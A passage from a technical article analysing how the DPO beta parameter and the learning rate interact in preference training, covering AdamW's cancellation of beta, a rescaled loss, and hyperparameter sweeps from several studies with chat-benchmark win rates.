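where epsilon is a tiny number, 1e-8 by default, that prevents division by zero. As Kingma and Ba note, multiplying every gradient by a constant multiplies the top and the square root by that same constant, so with epsilon at zero it cancels. AdamW changes only how the optimizer shrinks weights toward zero, which Mahadik and colleagues switched off in their DPO runs. They kept epsilon at 1e-8.

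The beta in front of the DPO derivative is such a constant. Write A for the average gradient and B for the root of the average squared gradient, both with that beta divided out. Kruzhilov shows that the step becomes

learning rate × A / (B + epsilon / beta).

The front beta remains only in the last term, which matters when epsilon / beta is comparable to B. When beta equals epsilon / B, the step is half as large as it would otherwise be. Kruzhilov estimated from the training logs of two runs that this value of beta was, at the start of training, about 0.0000007 for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback and 0.00001 for Mamba-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, on Anthropic's dialogues. At a beta of 0.01, the effect would therefore have reduced the first steps by roughly 0.1% or less. It shrinks further during training because the gradients grow.

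With AdamW, a small beta therefore suppresses the updates only at values far below those in any recipe. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback with AdamW, a learning rate of 5e-7 and five seeds per setting. The model clearly learned at a beta of 0.001, but at one millionth and below, the loss stayed near its starting value of 0.69 and the model stayed close to the reference. The warning about very slow convergence in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* is thus correct for SGD but hardly applies to AdamW at a beta of 0.01.

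AdamW doesn't cancel the beta inside the sigmoid, because the sigmoid's value differs between pairs and changes during training. A lower beta still lets each pair influence the updates for longer, but the steps no longer start out smaller. This should largely restore the textbook pattern, in which a lower beta takes the model further from its reference. Kruzhilov's AdamW runs on HelpSteer3 are consistent with this, although they used a rescaled version of the loss. The model moved more aggressively at a beta of 0.002 than at 0.015. A peak near 0.003 therefore shouldn't be expected with an ordinary AdamW recipe.

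The cancellation is less exact when gradients change quickly. By default, Adam's average of squared gradients covers about a thousand steps. Mahadik and colleagues' UltraFeedback runs lasted about 469 steps, so the large early gradients would still have affected the average at the end. If pairs saturate quickly at a high beta, the later steps should shrink even under AdamW.

Gradient clipping, which scales a gradient down when its overall length exceeds a cap, also keeps update size from simply scaling with beta. In the HelpSteer3 runs, the early gradient length was about 125 × beta. A cap of 1.0, the value Mahadik and colleagues used, would start to clip those gradients at a beta of about 0.008. With SGD, raising beta further would no longer enlarge the first steps. This threshold will vary with the model and training method because gradient length does.

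With SGD, dividing beta by ten and multiplying the learning rate by ten keeps the first update the same. With AdamW, the same adjustment would make the first steps about ten times too large. Changing beta and the learning rate together can still be worthwhile with AdamW, but not to compensate for the factor of beta in front of the gradient.

### A loss that separates the two roles

Multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't change which model minimizes it, so the choice of constant is a convention. Researchers have used different constants for IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss. Tang and colleagues write the loss as (beta × m − 1)², whose derivative at the start is −2 × beta. Kruzhilov writes it as (m − 1/(2 × beta))², whose derivative at the start is −1/beta. The two losses have the same optimum, apart from a factor of two in the definition of beta, but with SGD a lower beta makes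 the first updates smaller in Tang's version and larger in Kruzhilov's.

Kruzhilov proposes to remove the front factor from DPO by dividing its loss by beta and subtracting a constant, so that the loss starts at zero:

rescaled loss = (−log sigmoid(beta × m) − log 2) / beta.

When the DPO loss is divided by beta, its derivative with respect to the margin m is −sigmoid(−beta × m), which starts at −1/2 for every beta. The learning rate then sets the size of the first steps, and beta sets only how soon a pair's gradient becomes negligible. For any positive beta, the rescaled loss ranks all models in the same order as the ordinary loss, so it has the same optimum. The derivative's size falls to the threshold tau at a margin of log((1 − tau) / tau) / beta, so halving beta always doubles this stopping margin, without the dead zone or peak that occur with the ordinary loss.

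With SGD, the two losses should produce the same run if the rescaled one uses beta times the ordinary learning rate. Kruzhilov tested this on HelpSteer3 at a beta of 0.01, using eight pairs of runs with matching seeds and learning rates of 2e-4 for ordinary DPO and 2e-6 for the rescaled loss. On AlpacaEval 2, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as judge, the length-controlled win rate was 54.7% for ordinary DPO and 55.5% for the rescaled loss. On the strictest IFEval score, they reached 80.1% and 81.2%. Neither difference was statistically significant, though eight pairs could be too few to detect a small one. Kruzhilov was testing for equivalence and does not claim that the rescaled loss beats DPO with a retuned learning rate.

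As beta goes to 0, the ordinary loss becomes constant, so the model learns nothing from it. The rescaled loss still has a usable limit, −m/2, which gives every pair the same weight however well the model already separates it. Apart from a constant factor, this is DPO without its sigmoid weight. Rafailov and colleagues had found that this version can make a model degenerate, and in Kruzhilov's runs it was less stable than training with any positive beta.

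With AdamW, switching to the rescaled loss should change training very little, since the optimizer already cancels most of the factor that the new loss removes. A cap on gradient length would need adjusting, because the raw gradients become a hundred times larger at a beta of 0.01. The main benefit would be that the logged losses differ between runs whose models differ widely, whereas the ordinary loss can be nearly the same for such runs when they use different betas.

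## Which combinations of beta and learning rate work best?

In late 2023, a lower learning rate got much of the credit for making DPO work on large chat models. Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, a newsletter post by a Tülu 2 developer, noted that Zephyr and Tülu 2 had both used 5e-7, which is 600 times lower than the 3e-4 it gives as the usual default in machine learning. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model trained successfully on the first attempt with settings copied from Zephyr, which the developer had never seen happen before.

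The evidence for 5e-7 was two successful models, not a comparison of learning rates, and the author suspected that the UltraFeedback data had also helped. The DPO paper's rate was only twice as high, so the correction mattered mainly to people who had started from the usual fine-tuning rates or TRL's defaults. Both models' papers report a beta of 0.1, so their success doesn't show whether 5e-7 works with any other beta.

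The best beta may well depend on the learning rate, because with AdamW a higher learning rate and a lower beta should both move a model further from its reference model. The most useful experiments therefore vary both settings together.

### A grid over eight models

Mahadik and colleagues published the most detailed experiment of this kind in October 2026. They trained Qwen3 models at 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B parameters, and repeated the main part of the experiment on Llama 3.2 1B and 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used the Dolci-Instruct datasets, which Ai2 released with Olmo 3, for both SFT and DPO.

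Mahadik and colleagues trained every model with all nine combinations of three learning rates (1e-6, 2e-6 and 4e-6) and three betas (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). For the Qwen3 models, they then added runs where the results looked promising, mostly at other learning rates. Each run lasted one epoch, or about 2,031 updates with batches of 128 pairs. The learning rate rose to its peak over the first tenth of training and then fell linearly. They used the standard DPO loss, AdamW and a single training seed.

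Mahadik and colleagues scored the finished models on eleven benchmarks. Four use a judge model to measure chat quality: Elo ratings, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. The other seven are fixed tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, including GSM8K, HellaSwag and IFEval. They converted each score to the number of standard deviations above or below that benchmark's average across the grid, then averaged the eleven results. The fixed tests therefore make up seven elevenths of the overall score.

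The choice of beta and learning rate mattered most clearly for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where the best and worst pairs differed by about 295 Elo points. DPO's gain over the SFT model was 176 points, equivalent to winning 73.3% of comparisons. If that gain refers to the best pair, the worst pair ended about 119 points below the SFT model and would win about a third of comparisons against it. The choice of seed is unlikely to explain the 295-point gap. It might explain differences between neighboring pairs, but one run per pair is not enough to tell.

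The following table lists the best pair for each model.

| Model | Pairs tested | Best overall (learning rate, beta) | Best on the chat benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 10 | 4e-6, 0.01 | 8e-6, 0.01 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 10 | 8e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.02 |
| Qwen3 4B | 18 | 2e-6, 0.01 | 4e-7, 0.01 |
| Qwen3 8B | 15 | 1e-6, 0.01 | 4e-7, 0.01 |
| Qwen3 14B | 17 | 4e-7, 0.01 | 4e-7, 0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9 | 2e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.01 |
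| Llama 3.2 3B | 9 | 4e-6, 0.01 | 2e-6, 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | 4e-6, 0.02 | 1e-6, 0.02 |

Among the Qwen3 models, the best overall learning rate rises between the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models, then falls by a factor of 20 by the 14-billion-parameter model. A lower rate is unlikely to be better for the largest model, since Mahadik and colleagues also tried 1e-7 and 8e-8 on it. The Llama models don't show the same decline, but they were tested over a much narrower range of learning rates, and the 8-billion-parameter model comes from a different release. For the larger Qwen3 models, the best learning rate was higher on the fixed tests than on the chat benchmarks, so the best overall rate depends on how the two groups are weighted. When Mahadik and colleagues weighted them equally, the best learning rate halved for the 4-billion-parameter model and fell from 1e-6 to 4e-7 for the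 8-billion-parameter one. The best beta stayed at 0.01 for all five sizes.

That consistency is weaker support for 0.01 than it looks, because some of it comes from how the grid was expanded. A beta of 0.01 was the only one tested at 8e-6 on the two smallest Qwen3 models, and at 4e-7 and 8e-7 on the 4-billion-parameter one. The best overall pair for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and two of the best chat pairs use these learning rates, so they weren't compared with other betas at the same learning rate. The nine shared runs give a fairer comparison, and 0.01 still had the best overall score among them for every Qwen3 model.

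The table makes the best pair look more certain than it is. Mahadik and colleagues redrew the set of benchmarks at random many times, with repeats allowed, and checked whether the same one of the nine shared pairs still scored best. For the overall score, it did in 48% to 71% of draws, depending on the model, compared with 11% expected by chance. The winners therefore aren't arbitrary, but a slightly different set of benchmarks could easily have produced a different one.

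### The grid does not include 0.1

The lowest beta in the grid, 0.01, works best for seven of the eight models. The best value could therefore be even lower, and Mahadik and colleagues advise extending the tested range when the best setting lies at its edge.

Mahadik and colleagues never compared a beta of 0.01 with the default of 0.1. The shared grid stops at 0.04, and the only higher value in any of the main runs is 0.08, which they tested on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On this data, 0.01 beat 0.02 and 0.04 in most cases. Whether 0.1 would do even worse depends on whether performance keeps falling as beta rises.

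Before building the grid, Mahadik and colleagues ran a preliminary search that included higher betas. They ran 20 trials for each Qwen3 size, using an algorithm to choose each trial's learning rate and beta based on earlier results. Beta could range from 0.01 to 1, except for the smallest model, where the minimum was 0.05. The search aimed to minimize DPO loss on held-out pairs, and the best trials had betas between 0.011 and 0.064.

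This is only weak evidence against 0.1. Losses at different betas aren't comparable, so a search for the lowest loss doesn't compare them fairly. The winning learning rates also ranged from 4.4e-6 to 4.7e-5, far above most of those in the later grid. These runs started from SFT models with a different training loss, which is why Mahadik and colleagues kept them separate from the main results.

### SmolLM3 did best at 0.1

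Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes sweeps that did include a beta of 0.1. Hugging Face varied the learning rate and beta separately when training SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model that can either answer directly or write out extended reasoning first. It then compared average benchmark scores in both modes with those of the SFT model.

The sweeps used APO-zero instead of the DPO loss. APO-zero has a separate term for each response, which rewards the model for making the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, whereas DPO depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Hugging Face chose APO-zero after it improved IFEval by 15 to 20 percentage points over the SFT model and gave the best results on other benchmarks among the losses tested. Beta still multiplies log-ratios in nats, but the best value for APO-zero isn't necessarily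 the best for DPO.

Hugging Face tried DPO learning rates from 1e-7 to 1e-5, after using 2e-5 for SFT. Rates about ten times lower than the SFT rate improved the model both with and without extended reasoning, while higher rates made it worse with extended reasoning. Without extended reasoning, 5e-6 scored best, but mostly because of one coding benchmark, so the team chose 1e-6. The team recommends trying rates 5 to 20 times lower than the SFT rate.

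The results of Mahadik and colleagues allow a rough test of this rule. They trained the starting models for their DPO runs with an SFT rate of 3e-5, so the rule gives a DPO range of 1.5e-6 to 6e-6. The best overall rates for the Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters fall within that range. So do the best rates for all three Llama models, though the Llama runs tested little outside it. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the best rate was 4e-7, which is 75 times below the SFT rate. The rule may suit small models like SmolLM3, but a search that followed it would have missed the best settings for the 14-billion-parameter model.

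Hugging Face tested beta values from 0.01 to 0.99, and 0.1 worked best both with and without extended reasoning. Lower values left the model worse than it was after SFT, while several values gave similar results without extended reasoning. Hugging Face recommends a range of 0.01 to 0.5 for future searches.

The results at low beta are nearly the opposite of those from the Qwen3 grid, where a beta of 0.01 worked best. The two experiments differ in their loss, preference data and benchmarks, among other things. To train extended reasoning, Hugging Face paired answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. A model that has to sustain long chains of reasoning may also tolerate less movement from its reference than one judged partly on chat.

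Hugging Face interprets the result differently. Its playbook says that lower beta values keep the model close to the reference, which reverses the usual meaning, and concludes that following the preference data matters more than staying close. Under the usual meaning, the runs with a beta below 0.1 probably moved furthest from the reference. Their poor scores would then mean that the models had moved too far, and the playbook's warning that higher values may erase capabilities would apply to lower values instead. The reversal doesn't affect the scores, so they are a better guide than the playbook's explanation for deciding which way to adjust beta.

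### Editing molecules

Most chat scores can't show how beta and the learning rate work together, because a low score might mean that a model changed too much or too little. A drug design task can distinguish these cases. Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffold-Conditioned Preference Triplets for Controllable Molecular Optimization with Large Language Models*, trained language models to edit molecules written as text. The model should improve properties such as absorption or binding to a target while preserving most of the original structure. The similarity between the original and edited molecules, on a scale from 0 to 1, directly measures the size of the edit.

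Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with LoRA, first with SFT and then with DPO. DPO ran for three epochs with AdamW and batches of 128 pairs. Their sweep combined four learning rates with three betas on five tasks, each with 500 test molecules. For every molecule, they generated 20 candidates with the model and used a property predictor to pick the best one. The success rates in the sweep are all multiples of 0.2 points (one molecule in 500), which suggests a single run per setting, although they averaged several runs for their main results.

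The hardest task required improving four properties at once. Each cell in the next table gives the average similarity to the original molecule, then the success rate.

| Learning rate | Beta 0.1 | Beta 0.3 | Beta 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5e-7 | 0.49, 53.2% | 0.49, 52.6% | 0.49, 51.2% |
| 1e-6 | 0.47, 55.2% | 0.48, 54.4% | 0.48, 53.6% |
| 5e-6 | 0.35, 74.4% | 0.39, 66.4% | 0.39, 64.6% |
| 1e-5 | 0.27, 82.0% | 0.32, 72.6% | 0.34, 72.2% |

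The SFT model had a similarity of 0.52 and a success rate of 51.8%. Raising the learning rate made the edits larger at every beta. Lowering beta also made them larger, but only when the learning rate was high enough. At 1e-5, reducing beta from 0.5 to 0.1 lowered similarity by 0.07 and raised the success rate by almost ten percentage points. At 5e-7, the same change left similarity unchanged and raised the success rate by two points, so a sweep at that learning rate alone would have suggested that beta has little effect.

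Two different pairs also gave nearly the same model. A learning rate of 5e-6 with a beta of 0.1 gave a similarity of 0.35 and a success rate of 74.4%, while 1e-5 with 0.5 gave 0.34 and 72.2%. On the other four tasks, the two pairs differ by at most 0.02 in similarity and 1.2 points in success rate. In this part of the grid, doubling the learning rate roughly cancels a fivefold increase in beta, so the learning rate has the stronger effect, at least over the range tested.

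No single pair in this sweep is best, because the pair with the highest success rate on the four-property task also changes the molecules most. A chemist who wants to stay near a known drug might reasonably prefer a lower success rate. Xiong and colleagues used a learning rate of 5e-6 and a beta of 0.5 for their main experiments. On an easier task, every pair succeeded at least 95% of the time, so larger edits mainly brought larger improvements in the properties.

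These values don't carry over directly to chat training. A learning rate of 1e-5 was usable here with LoRA, but in preference training more generally it can make a model write incoherent or repetitive text. The molecule responses are also much shorter than chat answers. If a molecule takes about 40 tokens, a beta of 0.1 restrains each token about as much as a beta of 0.013 would in a 300-token chat answer. By this estimate, the lowest beta in the molecule sweep is close to the lowest in the Qwen3 grid, though the two sets of values don't overlap.

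### Searching for beta first and the learning rate second

Full grids take a lot of compute, so many teams tune one setting at a time. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe such a search in *Pre-DPO*. They started from Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), using both a base version of each that they fine-tuned themselves and the developer's instruct version. They trained the fine-tuned base models on UltraFeedback and the instruct models on new pairs built from each model's own answers, which a reward model had scored. All runs lasted one epoch with batches of 128 pairs.

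The first stage of the search used a fixed learning rate of 6e-7 and seven betas (0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1). The second stage combined the two best betas with four other learning rates, from 3e-7 to 1e-6. This takes 15 runs per model for ordinary DPO, while the full grid would take 35.

| Starting model | Selected beta | Selected learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 0.005 | 1e-6 |
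| Llama 3.2 3B, instruct | 0.05 | 6e-7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.005 | 8e-7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | 0.01 | 5e-7 |

All four searches included a beta of 0.1, but none selected it. This is some of the best evidence that 0.1 is too high for ordinary DPO on chat benchmarks. But for both base models, the selected beta was the lowest tested, and for the Llama base model, the selected learning rate was also the highest tested. Lowering beta and raising the learning rate both let the model move further from the reference, so the best pair may lie outside the tested range.

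The same paper's main proposal, Pre-DPO, trains the starting model a second time, with the already optimized model as the reference. The betas selected for Pre-DPO were between 0.05 and 0.2. A beta found with the starting model as the reference is therefore a poor guide when the reference is a different model.

Careful tuning also affects comparisons between methods, because a new method can look better if the DPO run it is compared with was badly tuned. *SimPO* (2024) reports beating DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard. Pan and colleagues cite that paper on how sensitive these methods are to their settings, and followed its approach of tuning each method separately. After tuning, SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 2.6 and 9.9 points higher than DPO's on their two base models, but slightly lower on the two instruct models, by 2.5 and 0.5 points.

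A two-stage search works well if the best beta is the same at every learning rate. If a higher learning rate calls for a higher beta, it can miss the best pair. The win rates in this example are invented:

| Beta | Learning rate 3e-7 | 6e-7 | 1e-6 | 2e-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 52 | 55 | 50 | 41 |
| 0.05 | 49 | 54 | 56 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 46 | 51 | 57 | 58 |
| 0.2 | 44 | 48 | 54 | 61 |

Suppose a team first compares betas at a fixed learning rate of 6e-7. A beta of 0.01 scores highest, at 55. If the team keeps only this beta and then varies the learning rate, 6e-7 is still best and the score stays at 55. Repeating the two stages wouldn't help, because changing either setting alone doesn't improve the score. If the team keeps the two best betas, as Pan and colleagues did, it also finds a score of 56 at a beta of 0.05 and a learning rate of 1e-6. The best pair in the table, a beta of 0.2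 and a learning rate of 2e-6, scores 61. The team never tries it in either case, because 0.2 had the worst score in the first stage.

The team could continue from 56 by varying beta again at 1e-6, then the learning rate at the new best beta, and so on. It would reach 61 only after running 15 of the 16 settings.

When Mahadik and colleagues repeated their nine shared runs on UltraFeedback, the highest learning rate (4e-6) with the highest beta (0.04) gave the best overall results for four of the five Qwen3 models. In their searches on the same dataset, Pan and colleagues tried learning rates only up to 1e-6 and selected a beta of 0.005. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies used different models, SFT data and benchmarks. But the very low betas in the second study may have been best only for learning rates up to 1e-6, and a higher rate with a higher beta might have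 done better.

Beta and learning rate can be searched together without a full grid. Mahadik and colleagues compared five methods for choosing pairs of values, with random search as the baseline, in simulations that used scores interpolated from their Qwen3 runs. The most consistent alternative was CQR, which uses completed runs to predict an untested pair's score and the uncertainty of that prediction. With enough time for about 16 full runs, two at once, CQR improved the average standardized chat score over random search by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the interpolation method. Random search was already a reasonable choice, with scores of 0.95 to 1.22. With enough time for only about two full runs, no method did detectably better than random search.

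## How much do chat win rates change with beta?

The 295-point Elo gap between the best and worst runs of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model came from changing beta and the learning rate together. Results from experiments that changed only beta vary widely. Lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.01 raised DPO's length-controlled win rate by more than ten percentage points in one sweep and by about two in another. Both sweeps started from a model with seven or eight billion parameters, trained it on UltraFeedback pairs and tested it on AlpacaEval 2. They differ most in the amount of training, which may explain much of the difference in their results.

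### From movie reviews to chat

The movie-review sweep in *Direct Preference Optimization* was designed to compare training methods, not to find the best beta. Four of its 22 runs used DPO. Most of the methods had their own setting for how far the model could move, which for PPO was a target KL divergence of 3, 6, 9 or 12. Rafailov and colleagues judged each method by how much reward it reached at a given divergence. DPO did better than PPO, even when PPO could use the true reward.

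On this measure, a model that gains a little reward by moving much further from its reference isn't necessarily better. Chat win rates don't penalize that movement. AlpacaEval 2 scores only the answers, so sweeps that use it should favor a lower beta, at least until the model has moved so far that its answers get worse.

In early 2024, Hugging Face ran a larger comparison on chat models, scored with MT-Bench. The launch script in *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms* covers 60 runs, with ten betas for each combination of two models and three losses: DPO, IPO and KTO, which is based on a theory of how people weigh gains and losses. The models were Zephyr's SFT model, trained on UltraFeedback, and OpenHermes 2.5, trained on pairs from the OpenOrca dataset. The learning rate stayed fixed. Nine of the betas ran from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. Hugging Face added 0.01 after finding that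 it "can be effective" in certain configurations. The grid has no values between 0.01 and 0.1, where later sweeps found most of the change.

Liu, Liu and Cohan tested that range in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). They started from three SFT models: the Mistral 7B model behind Zephyr, Tülu 2 7B, and a Qwen2 1.5B model they fine-tuned themselves. They followed Zephyr's recipe of three epochs on UltraFeedback, with batches of 32 pairs. They saved a checkpoint every 500 updates and chose the one with the lowest loss on held-out pairs, whereas the Zephyr team kept the final model.

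Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) report the steepest change in win rate. Their paper, *LSC-DPO*, is about adjusting beta during training and uses ordinary DPO as a baseline. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on UltraChat, a set of example conversations, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback for one epoch at each of five betas. Every run used AdamW, batches of 128 pairs and a learning rate of 5e-7.

| Sweep | Starting model and pairs | Learning rate | Betas | Measure | Result |
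|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Direct Preference Optimization* | GPT-2-large; movie reviews | 1e-6 | 0.05, 0.1, 1, 5 | Sentiment classifier and KL divergence | No best beta named |
| *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms* | Zephyr's SFT model, UltraFeedback; OpenHermes 2.5, OpenOrca | One fixed value | 0.01, and 0.1 to 0.9 | MT-Bench | 0.01 effective in some configurations |
| Liu and colleagues | Mistral 7B, Tülu 2 7B and Qwen2 1.5B after SFT; UltraFeedback | Zephyr's recipe (5e-7) | 0.005 to 0.1; also 0.001 for Qwen2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Best at 0.01 or 0.02 |
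| Qu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B after SFT; UltraFeedback | 5e-7 | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Best at 0.01 |

The next table gives the length-controlled win rates, in per cent, from the last two sweeps. Both papers report one score per setting. "Degenerate" means the model's output had broken down.

| Beta | Mistral 7B | Tülu 2 7B | Qwen2 1.5B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
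| SFT model, no DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| 0.8 | – | – | – | 6.6 |
| 0.3 | – | – | – | 8.3 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 4.8 | 8.7 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 10.4 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 | 5.9 | – |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 19.2 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | degenerate | 5.5 | – |
| 0.001 | – | – | degenerate | – |

### Which differences are larger than the noise?

Qu and colleagues report a standard error of 1.0 to 1.2 points for their AlpacaEval 2 scores. If the errors of two runs are independent, noise is unlikely to explain a difference of more than about 3 points between their scores. Comparing the two models' answers to each instruction could detect somewhat smaller differences. But the standard error reflects only the limited number of instructions, and retraining with a different seed would add more variation.

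By this standard, the 8.8-point drop on Llama 3 from a beta of 0.01 to 0.05 is real. Each of the smaller steps after it could be noise, but the total drop of 3.8 points from 0.05 to 0.8 probably isn't. At the default of 0.1, DPO scored only 1.9 points above the SFT model, which is too small a gap to show on its own that DPO helped.

The Mistral, Tülu 2 and Qwen2 results are much less clear. Mistral's best score is 2.2 points above its score at 0.1, and its dip at 0.05 is probably noise. Tülu 2 and Qwen2 improve on their scores at 0.1 by only about one point at best. Liu and colleagues conclude that the best beta is significantly smaller than the 0.1 used in the Zephyr and Tülu 2 papers. Their results partly support this, because all three models scored higher at 0.02 than at 0.1, but the results for any single model are not convincing.

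Two Tülu 2 models trained at a beta of 0.1 give a rough idea of how much scores vary between training runs. The developers' released version scored 9.2%, and Liu and colleagues' own run scored 9.4%. The comparison is less certain for Zephyr because its paper and its published recipe give different betas. The released Zephyr model scored 13.4%, which is 0.6 points below Liu and colleagues' Mistral run at 0.1 and 2.8 points below their Mistral run at 0.01.

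Results from different teams can vary more. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, also trained Llama 3 8B on UltraChat and then on UltraFeedback, for one epoch with batches of 128. They searched over betas of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and learning rates from 3e-7 to 1e-6. Their best DPO model scored 16.0%, compared with 19.2% for Qu and colleagues. The search included the beta and learning rate that produced the 19.2%, so the 3.2-point gap probably comes from something else, such as the SFT model or the seed. Joining scores from different papers into a single curve would therefore be a mistake.

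The choice of beta can also change which training method appears better. ORPO, which needs no reference model, scored 14.7% in a setting that Liu and colleagues consider comparable. That is higher than the released Zephyr model and their own Mistral run at 0.1, but lower than their run at 0.01. A comparison that included DPO only at 0.1 would therefore have favored ORPO. These gaps are all less than two points, so none of the rankings is secure.

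Much of this would not have shown up in MT-Bench scores. DPO with a beta of 0.01 nearly tripled the Llama 3 model's length-controlled win rate but raised its MT-Bench score only from 6.3 to 6.6 out of 10. Hugging Face's 2024 comparison relied on MT-Bench, so it was unlikely to distinguish between neighboring betas.

### Where win rates turn down

Win rates can fall when beta is too low. Mistral's dropped from 16.3% at 0.01 to 12.4% at 0.005, which is more than noise would easily explain. Tülu 2 seems to have started to decline at a higher beta. At 0.01 it scored slightly below its SFT model, and at 0.005 its output broke down. Qwen2 still produced usable answers at 0.005 but not at 0.001.

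Setting beta too low is riskier than setting it too high, because it can ruin the model rather than just lose some or all of the improvement from DPO. For Tülu 2, the best value was only four times the value at which the output broke down. Qu and colleagues tested nothing below 0.01, so their sweep can't show how low beta can go before Llama 3's win rate falls.

Lowering beta kept improving the models' fit to the preference data even as their answers got worse. Liu and colleagues measured how often a model gave the higher probability to the better of two held-out responses. Mistral did so 43.5% of the time before DPO, 49.5% at a beta of 0.1, 60.5% at 0.01 and 70.4% at 0.005. Tülu 2 reached 68.0% at 0.005, even though it could no longer write usable answers at that setting.

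This measure ignores the reference model, unlike the log-ratio margin that DPO trains. For Mistral, the share of held-out pairs with a positive margin changed much less, from 71.8% at a beta of 0.1 to 76.6% at 0.005. The SFT model preferred the worse response in more than half of the pairs, so a small positive margin often wasn't enough to reverse its preference. A lower beta leads to larger margins, which reverse more of these preferences but also take the model further from its starting point.

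Liu and colleagues traced part of the damage to individual tokens. At lower betas, more tokens had probabilities very different from the reference model's. Some became less likely by 10 nats on average, a factor of about 22,000. The most affected of the common tokens was the marker that ends a response, which fits with the longer answers they saw at lower betas. DPO's loss depends on sums over whole responses, so it does little to prevent extreme changes to a few tokens.

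Shorter training may make a very low beta safer. Pan and colleagues selected a beta of 0.005 for both of their base models, and DPO at that setting raised the length-controlled win rate from 6.1% to 10.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 18.6% to 24.8% for Qwen2.5 7B. They trained for one epoch with batches of 128, whereas Liu and colleagues trained for three epochs with batches of 32, which is twelve times as many updates. The models also differed, so the number of updates may not fully explain the different results.

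### Was the learning rate too low for a large beta?

Qu and colleagues kept the learning rate at 5e-7 for all five betas. Their main experiments used a beta of 0.01, and the other four betas might have done better with a different rate.

If so, the runs with larger betas probably needed a higher learning rate. With AdamW, a larger beta mainly keeps the model closer to its reference. A model that has barely moved should score about the same as the SFT model, and the run with a beta of 0.8 did. Its win rate was 6.6%, compared with 6.8% for the SFT model. If the learning rate had been too high for that beta, the model would more likely have scored well below the SFT model.

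The amount of training provides an indirect test of whether the high-beta Llama 3 runs were undertrained, because more updates also let a model move further. At a beta of 0.1, Mistral achieved about 75% of its best improvement over its SFT model with twelve times as many updates as Llama 3, which achieved only 15%. This is consistent with undertraining but not conclusive, since the base models differ and Liu and colleagues may have selected some checkpoints from early in training.

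In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into six equal parts and trained Llama 3 8B separately on each, with identical settings. Each run lasted about 80 updates, and the DPO models scored between 7.7% and 10.5%, compared with 16.0% after training on all the data. Qu and colleagues' scores at betas of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3 all fall within this range, so too little training can look much like too large a beta. The comparison is rough because Jiang and colleagues sorted the pairs by how much the two responses differed before dividing them, so the parts weren't random samples.

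A modest increase in the learning rate may not make a large beta competitive. Jiang and colleagues also tuned their own variant of DPO, which gives extra weight to the tokens that differ between the two responses. They tried the same three betas and learning rates up to 1e-6, and chose a beta of 0.01 with a learning rate of 5e-7 for both Llama 3 and Mistral. But the extra weight acts like a larger beta on those tokens, so the variant may favor a lower beta than ordinary DPO does.

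The training logs from *LSC-DPO* give another reason to doubt that the learning rate explains everything. In the Llama 3 run at 0.01, the sigmoid factor in the gradient, sigmoid(−beta × m), settled at about 0.343. This corresponds to a typical log-ratio margin of

m = log(0.657 / 0.343) / 0.01 ≈ 65 nats.

At a beta of 0.1, a pair with a margin of 65 nats has a factor of only 0.0015, so it barely influences the updates. Most of each update would then come from pairs that the model still ranks wrongly or separates only slightly. A higher learning rate would change the model more, but probably wouldn't produce the same model as training at a beta of 0.01.

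With different preference data, a larger beta can also produce large gains at nearly the same low learning rate. For the instruct version of Llama 3.2 3B, Pan and colleagues selected a beta of 0.05 and a learning rate of 6e-7. One epoch of DPO raised the model's length-controlled win rate from 19.0% to 36.3%. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers, whereas Llama 3 8B gained only 3.6 points at the same beta with UltraFeedback pairs.

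A direct test would give every beta its own best learning rate and then compare chat scores. The UltraFeedback grid by Mahadik and colleagues comes closest. Its highest beta, 0.04, did best for most of the Qwen3 models at a learning rate of 4e-6, eight times the rate in the Llama 3 sweep. But that ranking combined chat scores with fixed tests, and the grid ended well below 0.1. Chat scores could differ much less between betas of 0.01 and 0.1 than the Llama 3 sweep suggests if the runs at 0.1 train for longer or at a higher learning rate. For a single epoch on UltraFeedback at a learning rate of 5e-7, a beta of 0.01 is clearly better than 0.1.

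### Would another judge choose the same beta?

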